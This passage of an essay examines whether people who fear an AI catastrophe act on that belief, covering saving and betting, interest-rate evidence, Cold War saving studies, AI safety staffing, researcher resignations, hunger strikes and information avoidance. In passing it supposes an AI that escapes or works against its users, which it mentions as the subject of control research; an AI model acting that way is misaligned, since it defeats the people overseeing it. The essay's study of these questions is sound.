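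Other worried people keep saving. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss AI risk at length. Only two people had replied within a few hours, and neither had stopped. One, posting as Ustice, was trying to be more careful with money because the years ahead would be strange even if things went well, and money wouldn't matter if they went badly. Ustice added that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%.

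That is a good reason not to spend everything, but a weaker reason to save as much as before, because savings are useful only if the world survives. With a 20% chance of living to spend the money, the saver in the model would cut saving from 15% of income to 3.4%. The other half of Ustice's comment could justify saving more. A person who thinks AI might take her job before it causes a catastrophe has an ordinary reason to build up a reserve, and this could easily outweigh the effect of a 0.5% hazard rate.

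### Why bets on extinction fail

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct, but the bet can work if the skeptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still around in 2030. Doubling the money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have earned 2.8% above inflation elsewhere, the $100 would have grown to $143, so he would expect to gain from the bet if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 28%.

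This kind of bet is a loan and has the same limits. Caplan could trust Yudkowsky to repay $200 because both are public figures with reputations to lose. A bank lending $200,000 would want collateral, such as a house, and a borrower who must keep an asset worth as much as the loan can't spend everything she has before the world ends. Lenders who ask for no collateral charge more interest. At a rate of 9% above inflation, borrowing to spend would make sense only for someone who put the risk of extinction above about 6% a year, or 71% within 20 years.

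Chow and colleagues still think that, short of such extremes, worried people should borrow more, or at least save less. In their example, someone sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5, and borrowing remains attractive at any interest rate below 100%. They suggest spending the money on AI safety work rather than parties. The advice is sound at those odds, and it works even if nobody else notices the danger. But at a risk of 0.5% a year, the same reasoning raises the highest interest rate worth paying by only about half a percentage point.

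Many of the remaining bets fail because of timing. To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back later for less. If the price rises by 7% a year, it doubles in about ten years, and someone who shorted $10,000 of shares has lost $10,000 by then, even if the crash comes in year eleven. Optimistic investors run the same risk over shorter periods. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026, as Cowen mentions in an article arguing that little could slow AI's advance.

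### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known advocate of the argument from financial behavior. He asks worried people why they are not short the market, and he thinks their excuses are bad finance. When some say they don't want to gamble, he answers that shorting would be a hedge for someone with their beliefs.

Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* responds to the objection that nobody can collect after the apocalypse by arguing that a person can collect before it. It proposes shorting some markets or "going long volatility", meaning buying assets that gain value when prices swing sharply. It suggests that the proceeds could relieve suffering in Somalia for the few years that remain.

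In a more recent post, *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only in a crash, and keeping the rest of one's money invested as usual. These options give their owner the right to sell a share or an index at a fixed price far below today's, so they are cheap. This requires no borrowing, and a person who turns out to be wrong has only bought insurance she didn't need. Some people object that markets are bad at pricing strange, distant risks. Cowen replies that in that case the puts are underpriced and worth buying. He concludes that the worriers intuitively believe AI "really won't be that bad after all", which conflates the charge that they are insincere with the claim that the danger is small.

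The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, gives what seems the best reply. In his median scenario AI boosts the economy enormously, so shorting the market would be a terrible idea. He sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

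Cowen replies that owning shares is an easy bet because they bring a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong, so only short positions "reveal your true soul." That is a fair criticism of people who hold Nvidia. But Yglesias also knows safety advocates who recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money call options on index funds. These options give the right to buy at a fixed price and pay only if the market rises steeply, so their owners can lose the whole stake if the economy continues as normal. By Cowen's standard, those owners are making a real bet on an AI boom, though not on AI being dangerous.

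Cowen also disputes the idea that the end will come as a complete surprise. He argues that worriers who don't expect even a partial fall in prices beforehand are predicting that years of further evidence will persuade no more investors, and he takes this as a sign of a weak argument. He assumes that an investor who became worried would sell. One who reasoned like Chivers would buy, so many people could accept the argument without prices falling. Concern has spread since 2023, at least among the liberals YouGov polled.

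What survives of Cowen's challenge is the advice to insure against a visible decline. A large cyberattack or a fatal accident could frighten investors some years before anything worse, and a person who made money from that crash could spend it on preventing the rest. How attractive the puts are depends on her hazard rate. Suppose that they pay 20 times their cost in a crash, and that half of all AI catastrophes would follow a crash by long enough for her to use the money. Each dollar of puts then has an extra expected payout, on top of what it earns from ordinary crashes, of

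*h* × ½ × 20.

For someone who expects a 50% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, that is 35 cents a year, which is a good reason to buy crash insurance. At 10% it is 5 cents. Sellers usually charge more than they expect to pay out, and 5 cents may not cover the difference. Cowen's plan would also cost between $100,000 and $200,000 over 20 years, more than most households could spend on such insurance. His challenge is therefore reasonable for well-off people who expect disaster soon, but it has little bearing on a voter who thinks extinction is possible.

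Betting that interest rates will rise is an alternative to betting against shares, and at least one prominent safety researcher has tried it. Chow and colleagues note that Paul Christiano wrote publicly about shorting 30-year US government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

### What do interest rates show?

The case for that trade is also the most careful attempt to show from prices that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. Chow and colleagues made it in an essay that they later developed into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from the formula for *r*. The hazard rate goes up if people expect AI to kill them, and growth goes up if they expect it to make them rich. In both cases people want to spend now rather than save, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. Long-term interest rates should therefore be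 high if investors expect powerful AI of either kind.

Real interest rates were low at the end of 2022, when the US government was paying 1.6% above inflation to borrow for 30 years. The economists compared this with a model in which the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 2% and rises to 4% by the late 2030s. The model assumes that its arrival brings a 15% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. It gives a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never arrives. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to rates, which had never gone above 5% in their data on inflation-linked bonds. They conclude that either such AI is a long way off or investors are badly wrong, in which case betting on higher rates could earn someone a fortune.

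The argument is much weaker as evidence about extinction in particular. In the model, changing the chance that AI turns out deadly from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so a high rate could reflect either fear of extinction or hope for growth. Most of the predicted increase comes from growth. The 15% chance of extinction is a hazard rate of only 0.3% to 0.6% a year, about the same as a 10% chance over 20 years. During 2022 the 30-year rate rose by two percentage points, which the economists attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. An extra half a point from fear of extinction would be impossible to detect among movements that large.

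Investors who foresee extinction may also fail to move interest rates. An investor can profit from rising rates only if other people come to expect extinction too, early enough for her to spend the winnings. If she thinks they won't, she does better to spend more now, and even a billionaire can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. Rates would rise only after tens of millions of ordinary savers had started saving less. Chow and colleagues reply that this argument assumes both a very sudden catastrophe and a market that is slow to learn, and that anyone who refuses the bet should be sure they believe both. That is fair, though Soares, for one, does expect events to move quickly once an AI escapes.

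Economists have since questioned whether powerful AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth brought new products, for instance, people might save their money until they could buy them. Maresca (2025) found an additional reason for rates to rise, in a model where households race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives. But in a later paper by the same economist, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth accelerates from 2% to 11% a year. These opposite predictions are a good reason not to read much into a low rate.

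The newest evidence on actual prices doesn't fit the original argument either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. If investors had reacted to faster progress with fear of extinction or hopes of general abundance, yields should have risen.

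Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a standard model, the average release would mean investors lowered the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty such reductions would total nearly 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a probability of about 3% a year, unless other news kept raising it. It seems likelier that they were reacting to something else. They may have expected slower growth in consumption, or expected the gains from AI to go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or thought that AI would improve the government's finances. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it does suggest that AI news affects how investors value the distant future, which the low interest rates of 2022 gave little reason to expect.

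### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

The Cold War is a more direct test, because many people then expected a catastrophe and economists have records of what they saved. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to Gallup figures that Russett and Slemrod cite. By 1989 the share was 29%.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) proposed that fear of nuclear war made people less willing to put off spending. He added measures of the nuclear threat to a standard statistical model of American saving after the Second World War. One was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to disaster. Saving tended to be lower when the threat seemed greater, and the estimated effect was large, but the tests were not conclusive. A single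 country's history contains only a few big changes in the threat, and taxes, inflation and pensions were changing too.

Comparing countries avoids some of that difficulty. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 wealthy countries from 1981 to 1984. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, holding other influences constant.

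That estimate is too large to be the direct effect of fear. If an additional 10% of people come to expect war and everyone else behaves as before, those people must each cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. Someone who had been saving 15% of her income would have to start spending down her wealth by 26% of her income a year. In the model above, even a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years reduces saving by much less than that. Either people who told pollsters that war was unlikely were also afraid and saved less, or the fearful countries differed from the others in ways that the study didn't account for.

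Evidence on individuals is more convincing. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be savers, and planned to save less, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. A gloomy temperament could still explain both the fear and the lack of savings if the psychological questions didn't fully measure it. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people's answers about the end of the world never connect with their behavior.

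Chow and colleagues consider studies of nuclear fear severely limited as evidence about extinction. Most people who feared a nuclear war could imagine surviving it, and a disaster that leaves survivors gives people a reason to save more. The economists put more weight on how individuals respond to news about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who find out later.

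People do plan around an early death when they have good reason to expect one. But someone who takes a genetic test can learn that she will almost certainly fall ill, and at roughly what age. Even the Americans who feared war in 1983 had a time frame in mind, since a 50% chance within ten years is a risk of about 7% a year, while the voters polled by The Argument gave no time frame.

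## What do worried people do at work and in daily life?

A small number of people who fear an AI catastrophe have quit their jobs, changed careers or gone on hunger strike, but many worried AI researchers keep building more capable systems. Work is in one way a better test of belief than saving, because researchers can choose to make AI more powerful, try to make it safer, or leave the field, while spending a pension early does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

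### How many people work on AI safety?

In September 2025, AI safety organizations employed the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, such as finding out why a model behaves as it does, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and the 600 technical staff would have made up at most 3% of them.

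Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend on who is counted. The estimate of 1,100 includes 25 people at OpenAI, while another puts the company's safety team at about 200. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, remarked that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. One tally found 373 people in safety roles at four leading companies, or 3.4% of their staff, but did not define a safety role. The estimate of 1,100 omits many people in China and at universities, and includes some who mostly study AI ethics more generally. Even if the true number were three times higher, safety would still be a small specialty.

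AI safety's share of published machine learning research is growing fast. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading conferences since 2019 by its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3%, or 999 papers, in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. The largest safety topic over the whole period was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which has many uses besides preventing a catastrophe. Only nine papers dealt with control, the study of how people could safely use an AI system that was working against them. So the share of papers aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe is probably well below 8.3%, although a lot of that work appears in blog posts and workshops.

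Broader counts give a lower share but far more papers. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 2% of all AI research, citing Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The Observatory's *AI safety* reported that American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world's total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, 24 times the number of safety papers at the three conferences. Most of the difference must come from counting all journals and conferences and from defining safety more loosely.

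In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Comparing that figure with the 8.3% of papers on safety doesn't show whether most of these researchers act on their view, because neither figure links a person's belief to that person's work. The 8.3% could come from the 70% each devoting about one paper in eight to safety, from a twelfth of all researchers writing about nothing else, or even, in principle, entirely from the 30% who did not ask for more priority. Wanting society to do more also doesn't commit a person to doing the research herself, just as someone can want more nurses without becoming one.

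Properly measuring the gap between what researchers believe and what they work on would require asking them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then checking what they publish. The closest evidence is that most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the organizations and funders dedicated to AI safety. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be checked, only 150 had a link to those groups. Many ordinary researchers have evidently moved toward the subject without changing employers. Some may be worried about catastrophe, and others may see safety as a good topic for a career now.

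Publications are an even weaker guide to the work of companies, which keep much of it private. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety* measured the share of the labs' published research that concerns safety, but acknowledges that this share may have little to do with their real priorities.

### Why do worried researchers keep building AI?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the heads of companies competing to build the most powerful AI, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

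People who build AI despite fearing it mostly say that someone else would build it anyway, that careful developers should be in the lead, that the benefits justify the risk, or that the work is too interesting to give up. These reasons can be sincere, or they can be excuses people came up with afterwards. One way to tell is to see what people do when their reason no longer applies.

**Someone else would do it.** Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have." He called the argument an excuse, which suggests that it didn't quite satisfy him. His regret then was mainly about people misusing AI.

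Amodei makes the same argument without apology in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. If one company does not build powerful AI, he writes, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if all democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on.

This is probably true for a junior engineer. If her employer could replace her with someone 95% as productive, her presence would speed up AI by only a twentieth of what her own work contributes. Any good she does in the job shrinks by the same proportion. The argument therefore removes a reason to leave, but her only reasons to stay are the salary and the pleasure of the work. It is also much weaker for people who are hard to replace, such as the founder of a leading company. Even Amodei's "nearly" implies that one company's withdrawal would slow AI a little.

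Anyone who sincerely makes this argument should welcome a rule that stops everybody at once, because nobody else could then do the work. Amodei's position is only partly consistent with this. He wants to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips, so that democracies can use their lead to build AI more carefully, but he calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Such a call requires little of the companies, so a better test will be whether they support a binding limit when a legislature is about to pass it.

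Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, says Anthropic is building a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet." Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Betting on a careful developer is consistent with stating a high probability of catastrophe, and even depends on it, because a harmless technology wouldn't need a careful developer. But the bet works only if the careful company acts differently when it matters and its progress doesn't push rivals to go faster. Several companies can also make the same bet, each believing it is the most careful, though most of them must be wrong about that.

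Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profit. But Amodei also writes that all the co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This is evidence against simple greed, although he offers the promise as an answer to inequality rather than to extinction.

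One defense of dropping the pledge is that a company that stops alone only lets someone less careful take the lead. But anyone who accepts both this argument and the calculated bet will find it hard to name a situation in which the company should stop. The bet may still be right, but it is weak evidence of what its supporters believe, because they would build AI whether the danger looked large or small.

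**The benefits justify the risk.** Hassabis has spoken of using AI to solve climate change, disease and poverty, and Amodei expects it to compress a century of progress into a decade. Suppose someone has *L* years left to live, and would gain *G* more if AI went well. If the chance that AI kills everyone soon is *p*, she can expect to live longer with AI than without it when

(1 − *p*)(*L* + *G*) > *L*, which means *p* < *G* / (*L* + *G*).

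If a researcher has 40 years left to live and successful AI would give her 20 more, building it raises her expected lifespan as long as the risk of extinction is below 33%. A researcher who puts that risk at the typical 5% or 10% can favor building AI without contradicting herself, at least if she ignores future generations and the billions of people who never agreed to the gamble.

However, the formula compares building AI now with never building it, and most critics want to build it later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, so at most nearly 4% of people would miss the benefits because of a five-year delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, but not if it cut the risk only to 8%. So people who give this reason need a view on how much a delay would reduce the risk.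 Those who cite the benefits but have never considered waiting are probably defending a decision they had already made.

**Some researchers continue because the work is interesting.** *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) records an exchange that year between the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Bostrom asked Hinton why he did research that he expected governments to use to terrorize people. Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb and said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards.

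This suggests that at least one eminent researcher regarded the respectable reasons as secondary, though it doesn't justify anything and Hinton didn't claim that it did. People do many things they think unwise because they enjoy them, and smoking isn't taken as evidence that a smoker doubts the link with cancer.

Hinton's later behavior still suggests that his belief was real. In 2015 he thought AI would arrive no sooner than 2070. By the spring of 2023 he thought it might take 20 years or less, and within a couple of months he had left Google. McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* relays a newspaper's remark that he no longer quotes Oppenheimer. He acted when the danger seemed closer, as one would expect of someone who took it seriously, though leaving a job is a smaller sacrifice at 75 than at 30.

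### Who has given something up?

Others have left earlier in their careers. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he could not have counted on that. He risked far more than participants do in the economics experiments on belief.

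*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself. He had decided that working for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, was not enough.

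A month later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A person could demand such strict precautions while thinking extinction unlikely. Resignations are evidence of serious concern, but the reasons people give range from fear of extinction to broken promises and bad management.

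After Coxon left Anthropic, some colleagues who shared much of the same fear stayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. They may have thought they could do more good from inside. Leaving would also have meant giving up a job, colleagues and possibly a fortune, and outsiders can't tell which consideration weighed more.

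These cases don't show how common such decisions are. Journalists report resignations one at a time, and people who quietly turn down jobs at AI companies don't make the news. Even a few dozen public departures would be a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at the leading companies.

Career changes are easier to count. Fellowships that train people for technical AI safety research expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. MATS, one of the best known, says 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the average acceptance rate were 5%, 2,000 places would mean 40,000 applications, though many people surely apply more than once. Some applicants mainly want to get into a booming industry. Even so, thousands of people seem willing to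 work on the danger but unable to find a place, partly because the field is short of experienced researchers to supervise them.

Hunger strikes are the most demanding protests so far. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. On November 23, 2026, an activist going by the name Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on another fast outside Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wants the company to stop work on self-improving AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Several people fasted with him on Thanksgiving. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and promised to end the fast if the company met any one of them.

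Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures such as hunger strikes. The gap is real, but it is little evidence that they are insincere. A hunger strike is very hard on the striker, and its effect on a company is uncertain. An advocate who is certain that AI will kill everyone could still decide that she would achieve more by talking to senators.

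### Do worried people use AI less?

Most people don't work at an AI company, so they can't resign from one, but they can stop using chatbots. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. If everyone answered both questions, at least 12% of adults were both worried and regular users. That is about a quarter of the worried, though the true share could be as high as all of them. In the same survey, 73% said they would let AI help with their daily activities at least a little, so at least 23% of adults were worried but willing to accept that help.

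Worry about AI and use of it may well be linked, but either could affect the other. People who distrust AI may avoid it, people who never use it may fear it more because it is unfamiliar, and frequent users may become alarmed as they see how capable it is. Age makes the link harder to interpret, since younger people tend to use AI more. Pew also asked about concern in general, which covers jobs, privacy and cheating at school as well as extinction.

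Even if research clearly showed that people who expect catastrophe use AI as much as everyone else, that would not mean they are insincere. If a company has 10 million subscribers, someone who cancels reduces its revenue by a ten-millionth. She gives up a tool that may help her keep her job, and changes the risk too little to notice. A boycott makes more sense as a way to join others or avoid taking part in something she thinks is wrong. Those are reasonable motives, but a person can believe in the danger without boycotting.

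### What happens as the cost rises?

The figures below suggest that fewer people take an action when it requires more effort or sacrifice. The figures come from different populations and concern different worries about AI, so only the large differences mean much.

| Action | Main cost | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a pollster they are concerned about a threat to human survival | A few seconds | 73% of US adults |
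| Say they intend to sign a petition about AI and jobs | A few seconds | Almost 43% of a sample in three countries |
| Sign that petition | A minute and their name | About 3% of the same sample |
| Sign the 2025 statement against superintelligence | A minute and their name | More than 100,000 people worldwide |
| Work for an AI safety organization | A career | About 1,100 full-time workers |
| Fast outside an AI company | Their health | A handful |

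The 2025 statement, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. The institute's March 2023 letter asking for a pause, which Hinton did not sign, collected more than 30,000 signatures. If all American adults answered as Quinnipiac's sample did, nearly 200 million would express concern about human survival. Even if every signer of the 2025 statement were American, there would be only about one signature for every 2,000 worried adults. Most of those who didn't sign had probably never heard of it. A far higher share signed in the petition experiment, where everyone received a link.

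Street protests draw fewer people than petitions. A demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 attracted dozens of people. Activists have since organized on a larger scale. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes an October rally outside OpenAI as part of a nationwide protest that called on Congress to regulate AI. But attendance at such events does not show how many people fear extinction. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes movements that include artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, many of whom have more immediate complaints.

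Small donors don't seem to fund much safety research. Among the conference papers, 120 credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, while 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic source. Acknowledgments wouldn't show individual gifts to charities, but if the worried public gave a lot, funds that pool donations would probably appear more often.

We would expect a decline like this whatever people believe, and people worried about climate change also mostly stick to easy actions. The two ends of the table are more informative. The drop from 43% to 3% was for a task that takes about a minute, so difficulty can hardly be the whole explanation. At the most demanding end, jobs in AI safety attract far more applicants than there are places, because they offer a salary, colleagues and a plausible way to reduce the danger. Signing a petition takes much less effort but offers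 none of these.

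## Are people avoiding the thought?

Some people probably avoid thinking about an AI catastrophe, but nobody has measured how many. The closest well-studied precedent is nuclear war, where most people seem to have been thinking about other things rather than avoiding a frightening thought. A reminder may be enough to get worried people to act if they have forgotten about the danger, but those who dread it will turn away from the reminder too.

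### Refusing to know

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews evidence that people turn down information that is both free and useful. In standard economic theory they have no reason to, because free information can't hurt someone who can ignore it. The paper's explanation is that information can make people feel better or worse, apart from any decision it helps them make.

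People avoid information when they know it is available and wouldn't take it even if it were free. A patient who skips a $500 test may be saving money, but one who skips a free test, or pays to get out of it, doesn't want the result. By this standard, a voter who hasn't thought about extinction since a pollster asked her about it in June isn't avoiding the thought, because nothing has brought it to mind since then.

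Some investors seem to avoid bad news about their money. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) tracked how often people logged in to their retirement accounts and found that logins fell by 9.5% after the market went down. Cost and forgetfulness don't explain the drop, since logging in was free and a forgetful investor would have logged in as often after a bad day as after a good one. But avoidance this modest would explain little of the gap in The Argument's poll, where about nine in ten of the voters who called extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues.

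But extinction is worse than a fall in the stock market, and people seem to avoid information more when they fear it more. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, participants could pay to avoid a blood test for either of two types of herpes. They were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type.

Avoidance should also be more common when people can do nothing with what they learn. Suppose reading about AI risk would upset a voter by an amount *D*, and there is a chance *c* that it would lead her to a better decision, worth *b* to her. She does better to avoid it if

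*D* > *c* × *b*.

A medical test with a 10% chance of leading to a treatment worth $10,000 to the patient is worth up to $1,000 of distress. By the same reasoning, if a voter thinks nothing she does will affect AI, news about its dangers has almost no practical value to her, and even slight unpleasantness is a reason to change the channel.

But in that case, avoidance does little to explain why she doesn't act. Even if she forced herself to read everything, she would still see nothing useful to do. Avoidance explains the gap only among people who would have acted if they had faced the thought.

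### Numbness and nuclear war

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied survivors of Hiroshima who were too shocked to respond rationally to the world around them. He called their condition "psychic numbing" and later argued that everyone who lives with nuclear weapons has it to some degree. As the sociologist Kari Norgaard recounts in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Lifton described an "absurdity of the double life", in which people knew that they and everyone they loved could die at any moment, yet carried on with their routines as though they didn't know.

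In 1986, some people in the antinuclear movement argued in *Scared stiff*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that activists had numbed many people with their "bombing run" tactics and should appeal to more positive emotions instead. This is good advice if people are already frightened, but people who have not been thinking about the bomb might need to be frightened.

Numbness and indifference produce the same behavior, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) used more than 50 studies going back to 1945 to try to establish what ordinary Americans thought, felt and did about it. Her 1987 review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, is a companion to that paper.

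People pictured nuclear war as complete ruin. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," one person told interviewers. Typical descriptions contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about material damage than about people, whereas Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human misery. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s.

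Many people also thought nuclear war was quite possible. People sampled in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at a third on average, and people sampled in Chicago put it at a half. When Gallup asked Americans about the next ten years, roughly half said nuclear war was unlikely and a quarter said it was fairly likely.

Yet people seldom thought or worried about nuclear war, though they reported fear and sadness when researchers asked. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union agreed to one too. But most did not write to politicians, join or give money to antinuclear groups, or sign petitions.

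Fiske multiplies these beliefs and concludes that the average American saw about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. She compares this American to a friend with cancer who faces similar odds, rarely worries about it, and goes on with her life. Some people call the friend brave and adaptable, and others say she is in denial.

Fiske mostly rejected the second description, at least for the public. Most people pay little attention to politics and do almost nothing political except vote, so their inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation. They also doubted their actions would make any difference, and they may have been right. Activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than other people's. Activists differed mainly in that they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed citizens could prevent it. Fiske also warned her colleagues about false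 consensus bias, the tendency to assume other people share one's own attitudes. Psychologists who were alarmed about nuclear war could too easily conclude that everyone else must be alarmed underneath.

The best evidence on whether people were avoiding the thought comes from studies, reviewed by Fiske, of reactions to *The Day After*, a television drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war that aired in November 1983. Afterward, people spent more time thinking about nuclear war and were far less likely to say they put it out of their minds. If most people had been avoiding the thought, the film should have made them try harder to avoid it. Some people called an antinuclear phone number or contacted campaign groups, mainly to ask for information. Even people who hadn't watched thought about nuclear war more, because the news covered it so heavily.

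It looks as though people had not been paying attention and then began to. The extra attention faded after several weeks, which fits either explanation. The film had no measurable effect on opinions about nuclear policy, and Congress did not receive a flood of mail.

The same studies also contain signs of avoidance. Some people must have said before the film that they put nuclear war out of their minds, since fewer said so afterwards. Viewers called the film numbing as well as frightening, and people felt more hopeless about nuclear war after it aired. Those who dreaded the subject most may have ignored the coverage. Therapists reported deep-seated fear in some patients, but people in therapy with a known peace activist are not typical. Fiske pointed out that nobody had combined interviews of that depth with a representative sample.

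People had different reasons for not worrying much about nuclear war. Survivalists thought it fairly probable but expected to live through it, and weren't worried. The group researchers called altruistic fatalists thought war quite possible and impossible to prevent, yet also reported little anxiety. Some of these fatalists may have been suppressing their fear, and others may have accepted what they couldn't change. Overall, the nuclear evidence suggests that most people simply don't think about the threat, while a minority of unknown size avoid thinking about it.

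### Silence in a Norwegian town

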